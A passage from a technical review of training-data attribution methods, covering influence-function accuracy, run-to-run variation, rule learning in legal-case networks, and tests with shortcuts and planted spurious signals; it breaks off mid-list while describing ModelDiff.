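where uᵢ describes how removing example i would shift the parameters, and H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss. The second sum is large when many examples shift the parameters in the same direction, as near-duplicates do. In tests on six combinations of datasets and models, this estimate matched actual retraining much better than the plain sum did. It would not find the two copies in the coin game, however. The model fits every case exactly, so every gradient is zero, and so is every uᵢ.

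A group's total effect can also hide opposing effects among its members. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a total near zero may mean either that every member has a weak effect or that large effects cancel. The paper divides a group into clusters of members with similar estimated effects on the parameters. The clusters' contributions add up to the group's original total.

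The coin game with one copy of the new case has a similar pattern. With the coin on the left and the wall on the right, the contributions to the answer add up to −1 in both models. In the wall-following model, each original case contributes 2 and the new case −5, so the original cases still push toward the wall but the new case outweighs them. In the other model, each original case contributes −2/9 and the new case −5/9, so all three push toward the coin. The breakdown reveals the conflict behind the wall-following model's answer, although both models now follow the same rule.

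### What do the top examples have in common?

Even a correct list of examples needs interpretation, because the examples share many properties and a reader can describe each property at several levels of generality, as Stone pointed out about the facts of a legal case.

Some of these properties, such as a coin beside the wall, may appear in the top examples only because every training level has them. If all the levels have equal scores, as in the first coin calculation, the top examples are an arbitrary sample. An investigator can check for this by comparing the top examples with randomly chosen training examples, but the comparison cannot separate properties that always occur together.

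Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the target was always a yellow diagonal line. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it was following color more than shape. "Go to the yellow line" would have accurately described every training example, but a reader could not have used that description to predict which object the agent would choose when one matched only the color and the other only the shape.

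The level used to decide between the coin and the wall has the same problem. It rules out "go to the wall", but the coin is also a round object, and reaching it ends the level. "Go to round objects" and "go to whatever ends the level" therefore fit this level as well as "go to the coin" does. Telling these rules apart would require a level that contains another round object, or one that ends when the agent reaches something else.

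## How stable are attribution scores, and how much does that matter?

The calculations in the previous section used exact scores for very small models. For a real network, investigators usually have only estimates, which may not match the true leave-one-out effect. Retraining the model with a different seed may change the true effect itself, and may even lead the model to learn a different rule from the same training data.

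### Estimates that miss the true effect

Koh and Liang had shown that influence functions worked for a small image network with about 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the method also worked for larger networks. For each test image, they removed the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, one at a time. Retraining from scratch would have taken too much compute, so they trained the finished model a little further without the removed image and measured the change in loss.

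The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects, which is 1 if both rank the training images in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs in ten classes. The "hardest" test image has the highest loss, and the "typical" one has the median loss. All these networks were trained with a penalty on large weights.

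| Network | MNIST, hardest | MNIST, typical | CIFAR-10, hardest | CIFAR-10, typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The estimates were good for the smallest network and poor for the deepest. The penalty on large weights improved some estimates and worsened others. On a dataset of 150 iris flowers, where the researchers could calculate the Hessian exactly, the penalty raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.97. For the hardest CIFAR-10 image, the estimates for three of the five networks were better without it.

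On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images. But the measured effects were unreliable too. Training the same model for two more passes through the data, without removing anything, lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the iris experiment 50 times in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023). They found no statistically significant effect of depth or width, although Basu and colleagues had reported clear declines with both. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, Epifano and colleagues also saw accuracy drop sharply as networks grew, so the two papers agree about larger networks.

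They disagree about the cause. Epifano and colleagues suspect the checking procedure. On MNIST, the test loss fluctuated during the extra training, which suggests that the model had left the minimum where the influence function was calculated. They also found that two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.85, yet only one closely matched the measured effects. They conclude that the earlier experiments don't show that influence functions are inaccurate. But if the procedure is faulty, its good results on small networks are also weaker evidence that influence functions are accurate.

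### What influence functions approximate instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch between influence functions and retraining to five sources:

1. Retraining starts from the original starting values, while the influence function starts from the finished model.
2. Damping keeps the parameters close to those of the finished model.
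3. Training often stops before it reaches a minimum, so further training changes the model even if nobody removes an example.
4. The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
5. Software can only approximate the inverse of the curvature matrix.

In neural networks, the first three accounted for most of the mismatch. The last two, which are errors in the ordinary sense, were usually at least ten times smaller. The influence function therefore approximated a different quantity from the leave-one-out effect, and did so fairly well.

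Bae and colleagues call this other quantity the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θ̂ stand for the parameters of the finished model and f(x, θ) for the model's prediction on input x. The PBRF for removing example z gives the parameters θ that minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θ̂)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖².

The first term penalizes any change in the finished model's predictions on the training data. D is a Bregman divergence, a measure of difference that, for a squared-error loss, is the squared difference between the two predictions. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. The PBRF describes how a finished model would change if it were made worse on one example but otherwise kept much the same.

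To test this, the researchers removed 20 random MNIST images, one at a time, and compared the changes in test loss. For a simple network, the influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with full retraining and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.81. The ranking of the examples was sometimes less accurate, with a rank correlation of only 0.52 for LeNet.

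This result supports using influence functions for some purposes, such as finding mislabeled examples, but it helps less with finding the learned rule. In the two-parameter model, the first two terms cancel because the model fits its only training example exactly, so the PBRF leaves the parameters unchanged. The influence score of zero is therefore exactly right as an estimate of the PBRF, even though it missed the example's leave-one-out effect.

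The PBRF also shows no change for the single coin-game level that separates the coin from the wall. Because the PBRF keeps the model close to its current behavior, it cannot show that the model would have learned a different rule.

Later work has nevertheless adopted this interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used it to justify applying influence functions to language models, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a classical response to the original formula's poor performance.

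### Effects that change from run to run

The leave-one-out effect may differ between training runs, so even a perfect estimator may not have a fixed value to estimate. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how much it varied. They used subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 150 and 500 training images, so that they could remove every image in turn. For each removal they trained ten models and kept the last five checkpoints of each, then compared these with models trained on all the images.

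They tested each effect with a p-value, the probability of seeing an average effect at least as large if the true average were zero. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. When the starting weights varied between runs, the average p-value for the true leave-one-out effects was 0.33 on MNIST and 0.69 on CIFAR-10. When only the data order varied, it fell to 0.025 and 0.49, so the starting weights were the larger source of noise.

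These figures may be too favorable, because the test treats every pairing of a checkpoint trained with the image and one trained without it as a separate observation. The 2,500 pairings come from only 20 training runs.

Attribution scores were noisier for larger models. With a fixed initialization on MNIST, the average p-value rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.79 for a vision transformer. Some pairs of training and test images had a consistent effect in most of the experiments, but they were rare. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs.

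One attribution method, which compares the directions of two gradients, gave scores that were much steadier than the true effects. Its average p-value on MNIST was 0.003, compared with 0.33 for the true effects. Consistent scores across several runs are therefore not enough to show that the scores are accurate.

The noise is hard to average away. Suppose removing an example raises the query's loss by 0.01 on average, but the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Measuring the effect with a standard error of 0.005 would take 800 runs with the example and 800 without it.

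Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that this makes leave-one-out effects noisy, not meaningless. They treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models and ask how removing an example would change that distribution. If P is the distribution of an output over training runs and P₋z is the distribution without example z, the distributional influence of z is

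Δ(P, P₋z),

where Δ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. It could be the difference in their means, the difference in their variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the outputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

One way to estimate how removing a training example changes the distribution of outputs across training runs is to train a set of models, use an attribution method to predict how each would change without the example, and compare the two sets of outputs. In a small regression problem, the removal that changed the distribution most made the outputs much more uncertain but shifted the mean only modestly. Removing a different example had the largest effect on the mean. On MNIST, the method also found images whose removal would reduce the variation between runs, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

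Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that common attribution methods can predict the leave-one-out distribution well, but Nguyen and colleagues found in one of their MNIST experiments that none of the methods' average scores correlated with the average true effects. Ten runs may be too few to estimate a weak average effect, which may explain part of the disagreement.

A distributional score could be useful when the seed affects which rule a model learns. Suppose that when a certain coin-game level is left out of training, every run outputs 0 when the coin is on the left and the wall is on the right. When the level is included, half the runs output 0.8 and go to the wall, while the other half output −0.8 and go to the coin. The level doesn't change the mean output, but the Wasserstein distance between the two output distributions is 0.8. An investigator could use this score to spot a level that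 makes the learned rule depend on the seed.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove, under conditions much weaker than assuming a single minimum, that the result of unrolling a training run approaches the influence function plus a component in the flat directions of the loss as the run gets longer. Leaving out that component, as influence functions do, hardly mattered in tests on predicting the strength of concrete, because almost none of the query's gradient pointed in those directions.

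It could matter more for separating queries, where the candidate rules disagree. In the two-parameter model, the gradient for input 2 is perpendicular to the flat direction, but the part of input 5's gradient that lies along that direction is about 26% as long as the whole gradient. The missing component is zero in that linear model but may not be in a nonlinear network. Good results on ordinary queries are therefore weak evidence that influence functions will work on separating queries.

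### Rules that change from run to run

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of a classifier built on the language model BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another. All the copies used the same training data and the same initial BERT weights, and differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of a small final layer.

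Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary new examples, and any two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to catch models that take a shortcut and assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. Such a model will wrongly answer that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

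On sentences with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the best copies had not fully learned the intended rule, and the worst followed the shortcut every time. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that training is equally likely to reach, so the one a given run reaches depends on chance.

Later work supports this explanation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that used syntax and those that used the shortcut lay in separate basins of the loss. An influence function calculated in one basin describes small movements around the bottom of that basin, so it cannot predict a jump to the other.

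Averaging over runs is a sensible way to reduce noise if every run learns the same rule. If runs learn different rules, the average may describe none of them. Suppose the seed determines whether a coin-game agent becomes the wall-following model or the coin-following model from the previous section. Removing the separating level changes the first model's output by 1.8 and the second's by 0.2. The average effect is 1, which is correct for the training procedure but wrong for both models.

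Ilyas and Engstrom express the problem by splitting the expected error of a prediction into two parts. If f is the output of one training run and f̂ is the output that an attribution method predicts for a given dataset, then

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f),

where E is the average over training runs and Var is the variance between them. A better method can reduce only the first term. If half the runs output 0.8 and half output −0.8, the best possible prediction is 0, and the remaining error is 0.64 however good the method is.

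Fixing the seed, as MAGIC does, removes the second term. This is the right choice for explaining a particular trained model, but the seed still affects what that model learned. All 100 copies of the BERT classifier had the same training examples, so a list of those examples doesn't show what made the copies differ.

### How accurate are estimates now?

Much of the evidence for fragility dates from 2020 to 2023, and some estimators have since become much more accurate, even for some large networks. Ilyas and Engstrom tested one of these, MAGIC, by removing random sets of 1% of the training data and retraining with the same seed. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better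 than guessing.

Methods that need less compute vary more. To test methods that follow the training run, Deng and colleagues dropped one example from one training step, repeated the rest of the run, and measured the change in loss. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and actual changes. Each range covers three learning rates, which control the size of each training step, and its lowest figure comes from the highest rate.

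| Model and training data | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.08–0.72 | 0.21–0.79 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.02–0.53 | 0.09–0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.37–0.48 | 0.73–0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions and answers | 0.16–0.33 | 0.28–0.67 |

All the models were trained with AdamW, so matching the formula to the optimizer helped in every case. Even then, a tenfold or hundredfold change in the learning rate could turn a useful estimate into a poor one. Errors also built up over the training steps after each example, so estimates were best for examples seen late in training. If a model learns a rule early, the scores may be least reliable for the examples that mattered most.

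Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts, without retraining, how large the error will be for each example. On MNIST, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. An investigator could use the formula to set aside the least reliable scores. The experiments did not include MAGIC, any model larger than Llama 3.2-1B, or reinforcement learning, where the agent's own behavior changes its training data.

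Another approach is to calculate how far a score could move if the training data were slightly different. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) does this for TRAK. For each score, it computes an interval that should contain the score for every dataset within a chosen distance of the original. If the intervals for two training examples do not overlap, their order is certified. In a test on CIFAR-10, the method certified 68.7% of pairs, while a version using ordinary straight-line distance certified none.

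The improvement comes from measuring distance in a way that accounts for how the model's features vary together. This also changes which datasets count as close to the original, so the two percentages describe protection against different changes. The researchers trained only the network's last layer, which has 5,130 parameters. The certificate covers changes in the data but not in the seed.

The intervals are also widest for queries unlike the training data, which is a problem because separating queries are often of this kind. The width depends on the query's self-influence,

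φᵀQ⁻¹φ,

where φ is the gradient of the output for the query and Q records how such gradients vary over the training data, plus a small constant in every direction.

In the wall-following model, φ is (1, 3) when the coin and the wall are both on the right, and (−1, 3) when the coin is on the left. With a constant of 0.01, the self-influence is about 1 for the first query and 361 for the second, the separating query, so the second query's interval should be 19 times as wide. The published algorithm caps a query's self-influence at twice the largest value in the training data, or about 2 here. The cap keeps the interval narrow but removes the guarantee for the separating query, which is the one that matters most.

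### What accurate scores would leave open

More accurate attribution scores do make some inferences safer. In the previous section's example with coins and walls of different sizes, level A scored about 3.1 and level B about 1.3 for the coin-following model. A higher score for B than for A would have suggested that the model followed the wall. An error of 2 in either score could reverse the order and suggest the wrong rule.

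But even accurate attribution scores can't distinguish between two rules if the data doesn't. In the simple coin game, the leave-one-out effects of zero have no estimation error and don't vary across seeds, yet they don't help determine whether the model learned a rule about the coin or the wall.

Accuracy matters more when the data contain cases that separate the candidate rules, but the usual tests may not measure the relevant kind of accuracy. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 coin-game levels have the coin away from the wall. Removing a random 1% of the levels would remove only about 20 of those 2,000, and the agent would probably still learn to pursue the coin. An estimator could predict the effects of many such random removals almost perfectly and still fail to predict the effect of removing all 2,000 levels together.

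Investigators also should not treat all variation between runs as noise, because some of it may reflect differences in the rules the models learned. If two copies of a model follow different rules but get the same scores for a query, investigators cannot use those scores to tell the rules apart. They could group the 100 copies of the BERT classifier by their answers to the swapped sentences, then check whether the scores for an ordinary sentence differ more between the groups than within them. If so, the scores contain some information about the rule; otherwise, making them more precise will not help with that sentence.

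## What do networks trained on legal cases learn?

To check what neural networks learn from legal cases, some researchers generated the training cases from a written rule, so they knew exactly what a network should have learned. Nobody has such a rule for real human-rights cases, so another study compared the cases that influenced a model with the cases that judges cited.

### An incomplete rule with 99% accuracy

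Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, tested whether a network could learn a legal rule from decided cases alone. He invented the hospital-visiting benefit that Van Woerkom and colleagues later tested for consistency. To qualify, a person must meet six conditions:

- be of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man)
- have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years
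- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live near an inpatient's hospital, or far from an outpatient's.

Twelve inputs described these facts, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant inputs. He trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on 2,400 cases, half of which qualified. On 2,000 new cases, the networks were 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% accurate, respectively.

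To test the age condition, he then built cases that met every other condition and varied the person's age from 0 to 100. The one- and two-layer networks approved people of any age. The three-layer network took age into account, but it approved people who were far too young, and it treated men and women as if their pension ages were 15 years apart instead of five. In a similar test of the distance condition, all three networks approved nearly everyone.

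The networks could ignore these two conditions and still score 99% because most people who failed one condition also failed others. Bench-Capon designed 200 of the 1,200 non-qualifying training cases to fail each condition and randomized their other details. He estimated that these people would fail each of the other conditions half the time. A network that applied only four conditions would correctly reject the 800 people designed to fail one of those. It would wrongly approve 400 × (½)⁴ = 25 of the other 400, which is about 1% of all 2,400 cases.

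So about 25 training cases contradicted the four-condition rule, but these were evidently too few for the networks to learn the other two conditions. When Bench-Capon tested the networks on people who failed exactly one condition, accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%.

He then retrained them on data where everyone who did not qualify failed exactly one condition. The three-layer network never learned the task, but the other two did. In the age test, approval now started at about 45 for women and 50 for men, 15 years too early but with the right gap. Under the distance rule, the decision changed at about 40 miles instead of 50. The one-layer network scored 99.25% on the original test both before and after retraining, so its accuracy did not reveal that its rule had improved.

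Bench-Capon also trained a network in reverse, from the outcome to the inputs, to see which inputs mattered. Two irrelevant inputs ranked above the person's sex, and distance appeared to have almost no effect. He concluded that examining a network might help test a guess about its rule but was less useful for coming up with one.

### Testing one part of the rule at a time

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) turned this approach into a general method in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*. An investigator first measures ordinary accuracy and continues only if it is high. Someone who knows the subject then builds, for each part of the rule, a test set in which only that part determines the right answer. A network can do well on such a set only if it has learned that part.

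In a longer paper with the same main title, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2022) repeated the welfare experiment with modern software, generating new data and retraining 50 times. The table gives the average accuracy of the one-layer network. In the "redesigned" training data and the "one failure" test, everyone who does not qualify fails exactly one condition.

| Training data | Ordinary test | One failure | Age and sex | Distance and patient type |
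|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 redesigned cases | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 redesigned cases | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

A network that approved everyone would score 50% on the distance test, so the first network had learned essentially nothing about the distance condition. The network trained on 2,400 redesigned cases did much better on both conditions than the one trained on 50,000 ordinary cases.

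Given the ranges of values in the ordinary data, a network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would score about 99.8% on the ordinary test and 83% on the one-failure test. The network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases came close to both figures. When Steging and colleagues removed the four conditions and the irrelevant inputs, networks learned the other two conditions almost perfectly from ordinary data, so those two were not too hard to learn in themselves.

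Another experiment used a real rule, the Dutch law on wrongful acts, in which ten yes-or-no facts determine whether someone must pay for damage they caused. Networks trained on 500 cases scored 98% to 99% on ordinary tests, but only 91% to 94% on a test of whether the act could be attributed to the person. Always answering yes would have scored 87.5% on that test.

The three-layer network's accuracy of 91.5% implies that it answered wrongly in about two thirds of the cases where the act could not be attributed to the person. Steging and colleagues report that it got 87.5% of these cases wrong, which does not fit their accuracy table. By either figure, the network mostly failed to learn that part of the law.

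In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij later applied the method to artificial cases about the right to a fair trial. Each case had 32 facts, which determined five issues. Redesigning the training data raised the score on the worst-learned issue from 93.1 to 98.3, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The gain was largest for small training sets and disappeared once roughly 30% to 40% of the facts in the training data were wrong.

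In all these experiments, the networks' answers to specially constructed cases exposed the missing conditions. None of the experiments used training-data attribution, but Steging, Renooij and Verheij tried SHAP and LIME in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* to estimate how much each input contributed to an answer. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary welfare cases, sex and patient type were missing from the 20 most important inputs, which revealed a problem. For the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, distance and patient type ranked high and the explanation looked sound. The network used both facts but combined them wrongly, and it scored only 64% on the distance test.

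Influential training cases would probably have been even harder to interpret. In the ordinary data, people who did not qualify failed about four conditions on average. Someone reading such a case would see several good reasons for the rejection and could not tell which the network had learned.

### Influential cases and cited cases

Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, used training-data attribution on real judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Their models read the facts of a case and predicted which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated. Valvoda and Cotterell used influence functions to score the effect of each of 8,344 training cases on each of 913 test cases, then compared the scores with the precedents available to the judges.

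They sorted the precedents in two ways. A precedent was "applied" if it had the same outcome as the new case and "distinguished" if it had the opposite outcome. It was also "positive" if the court had found a violation and "negative" if someone had claimed a violation but the court had found none. The sorting relied on outcomes alone, so a precedent could count as applied even if the judge had cited it only in passing.

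Valvoda and Cotterell did this for the cases that judges cited and for a much wider group that included every earlier case where applicants had claimed violations of the same articles. The table shows rank correlations between influence scores and precedents. F1 measures how well each model predicted outcomes, where 1 is perfect. The "simple" models predicted only whether there was a violation, while the "joint" models also distinguished rejected claims from articles that nobody had raised. LEGAL-BERT is a version of BERT trained on legal text.

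| Model | F1 | Applied positive, cited | Applied positive, wider group | All precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, BERT | 0.64 | 0.013 | 0.148 | 0.137 |
| Simple, LEGAL-BERT | 0.67 | 0.013 | 0.180 | 0.157 |
| Joint, BERT | 0.66 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| Joint, LEGAL-BERT | 0.68 | 0.008 | 0.078 | 0.085 |

The highest correlation, 0.18, was for the wider group. For precedents that judges had cited, the highest was 0.013. Correlations with distinguished precedents ranged from −0.026 to 0.020.

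The most accurate model agreed less with judges than the least accurate one did, with overall correlations of 0.085 and 0.137. But this comparison covers only four models with similar F1 scores, and the difference is mainly between the simple and joint designs. Within each design, the more accurate model agreed with judges at least as well as the less accurate one.

### Why was the correlation so weak?

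Part of the reason is that citations are rare. The training and test cases form about 7.6 million pairs, of which only 2,012 are cited, applied and positive. If a fraction p of the pairs belong to a category, the highest possible rank correlation is

√(3p(1 − p)),

which is about 0.03 for the cited precedents and 0.48 for the wider group. Even if a model's influence scores had ranked all 2,012 cited pairs at the very top, the correlation would have been only 0.03.

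Compared with that maximum, 0.013 is not as low as it looks. It means that a cited pair scored higher than a randomly chosen other pair about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For the correlation of 0.18, the figure is 69%. The influence scores therefore agreed moderately with the judges' citations, about as well as they agreed with the wider group.

Some of that agreement may have little to do with legal reasoning. Training on a case usually makes a model more confident of the same outcome on similar facts and less confident of the opposite outcome. Applied precedents would then tend to get high scores and distinguished ones low scores, even if the model had learned something useful from both.

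Valvoda and Cotterell conclude that the models do not use precedent as judges do. As further evidence, they sorted the precedents again using each model's own predictions instead of the court's decisions, and the overall correlation fell to 0.032 or less. But their formula measures how each training case affects the model's loss on the court's actual outcome, so it may miss the cases that led a model to a wrong prediction.

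Another study of the same court supports their conclusion without using influence functions. *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh, 2024) compared the passages that mattered most to a model with the passages that judges referred to. The correlations were between 0.003 and 0.094 in absolute value. Removing information about legal concepts from the model's internal representation did not significantly change its predictions. The model also recognized only about 10% of rejected claims, so it had not learned when a claim should fail.

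A model can also use earlier cases effectively without choosing the ones a judge would cite. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), the five features that mattered most for predicting outcomes all recorded how the most similar earlier cases had ended.

Errors in the influence scores could also have weakened the correlation. Influence functions are often poor predictors of the effects of retraining in large networks, and Valvoda and Cotterell did not report a retraining check. Removing some of the highest-scoring cases and retraining would show whether the models had depended on them.

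Retraining would not show whether citations accurately record what influenced the judges. Judges write their opinions after reaching a decision, and they may cite a case because it is a convenient authority or leave out one that influenced them. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also point to earlier research in which legal experts disagreed about which facts explained an outcome. So low agreement between a model and one judge's citations is weaker evidence than it would be if all judges gave the same reasons.

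The facts in a judgment can also reveal the result. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,158 claims from UK employment tribunals and identified 200 three-word phrases that seemed to give away the outcome, such as "respondents failed to". A simple classifier that saw only these phrases predicted outcomes better than law PhD students who had read the case summaries.

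Yet when Watson and colleagues removed the phrases before training, performance hardly fell. The models may have relied on legally relevant information in the remaining text or on subtler clues to the result. A language model had compiled the list of phrases, and a law professor who checked a sample agreed with only 53% of its choices. If the human-rights judgments contain similar clues, a model could predict their outcomes without learning much from the precedents that judges cite.

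A more direct way to study precedents is to change them and measure the effect. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave language models a written policy, a borderline request (for a refund, for example) and three past cases nearly identical to the request. For one model, changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 42 percentage points. The facts had the opposite effect. When the researchers hid the decisions, approvals were 26 points lower if the facts of the past cases supported approval than if they supported denial, perhaps because the request looked weaker by comparison.

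These past cases were in the prompt, so the experiment does not show that training cases work the same way. If they do, the outcome and the facts of a single training case could push a model in opposite directions. An influence score measures only their combined effect, so the case could score near zero even if the model learned a lot from it.

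## Has attribution found the rule when researchers already knew it?

The experiments with written legal rules used purpose-built test cases, not attribution. Other researchers have tested attribution on models where they already suspected a pattern, or had planted one in the training data or removed one from it, so they had some idea of what a good explanation should show. Attribution has worked best for confirming a suspected pattern and less well for choosing between stated alternatives. No one has yet clearly shown that it can discover a rule researchers didn't already have in mind.

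### A suspected shortcut

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) looked for the shortcut that McCoy and colleagues studied, where a model treats shared words as a sign that one sentence implies another. They trained a BERT classifier on 10,000 sentence pairs, and it labeled 84.6% of new pairs correctly. They then calculated how much each training pair influenced the classifier's answers to 30 test pairs designed to expose the shortcut.

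One test pair was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly answered that the first implies the second. The training pairs that most supported this answer had many words in common, but none of them turned a passive sentence into an active one. The pairs that most opposed the answer also had many words in common.

To measure this pattern, the researchers fitted a curve for each test pair:

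overlap ≈ a + bI + cI²,

where I is a training pair's influence score and the overlap is the share of words in its second sentence that also appear in its first. If c is positive, overlap is highest among the most influential training pairs, whether they support the answer or oppose it. The average c was about 0.0033 for the test pairs designed to expose the shortcut, but only 0.00065 for 50 ordinary pairs.

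In another test, the researchers added "not" to the second sentence of pairs where the right answer had been yes. The average c for word overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005, while the average for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003, so training pairs with negation became more influential.

A retraining test gave some support to the scores themselves. When the researchers retrained the model without the 10% of training pairs scored as most supportive of an answer, its confidence in that answer fell by 11.6 percentage points on average. Removing a random 10% made almost no difference.

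It is less clear that those training pairs mattered because of their word overlap. The average c was almost the same when the model answered yes (0.00328) as when it answered no (0.00330). Han and colleagues take this to mean that the model detects the overlap even when it answers no. But every test pair had complete word overlap, so its most relevant training pairs might also have high overlap whichever rule the model had learned. Checking this would require a second model known not to use the shortcut, and the experiment did not include one.

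Han and colleagues describe a pattern in the top examples as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it. It may not even be necessary, since training pairs that teach the same shortcut can hide one another's effects.

### Planted signals

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared faulty models with normal ones in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a signal in one class of training images, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty.

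To check whether a model relied on the signal, the researchers added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model faulty if this switched its answer to the planted class more than 85% of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10% of the time. They then used three measures to assess explanations:

- The known-signal measure tests whether a faulty model's explanation points to the signal when the query contains it.
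- The cause-for-concern measure compares faulty and normal models on queries without the signal. If their explanations are similar, an investigator gets no warning.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models on queries with the signal. If their explanations are similar, a normal model may look faulty.

For influence rankings, the researchers based these comparisons on the share of top-ranked training images that belonged to the query's true class.

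For all three signals, when the query contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it for faulty models than for normal ones. When the query did not contain the signal, a statistical test found no significant difference between the rankings from faulty and normal models. It also found no significant difference on the false-alarm measure, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. One possible reason is that the measure counts classes rather than signals.

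Counting classes can also be misleading because the signal appears in only one class. A faulty model's top-ranked images may all come from that class, which makes the ranking look sensible.

An investigator therefore has to query the model with an image that contains the signal, which usually requires already suspecting that signal. But anyone who suspects the hospital tag can add it to some images and see whether the model's answers change. The researchers had used this test to sort the models into faulty and normal ones.

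Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers with the help of explanations. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible false signals but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
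|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influence rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw influence rankings gave both models a 3, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The rankings seem to have made people more cautious about every model without helping them tell a faulty one from a normal one, and the warning did not help them do that either.

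Only the warned participants who saw scores for named concepts rejected the faulty model. Those scores estimate how much a concept such as "stripes" affects the model's answer, so someone has already chosen and named the feature. People who see influential training images have to spot the feature themselves. However, medians on a five-point scale could hide small improvements.

### Comparing two training procedures

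A list of influential examples may be easier to interpret next to a list from a different model. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, used this idea to compare two ways of training a model on the same data. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a datamodel for each test image under each training procedure. This gives two lists of scores, with one score in each list for every training example. Scale both lists to length 1.
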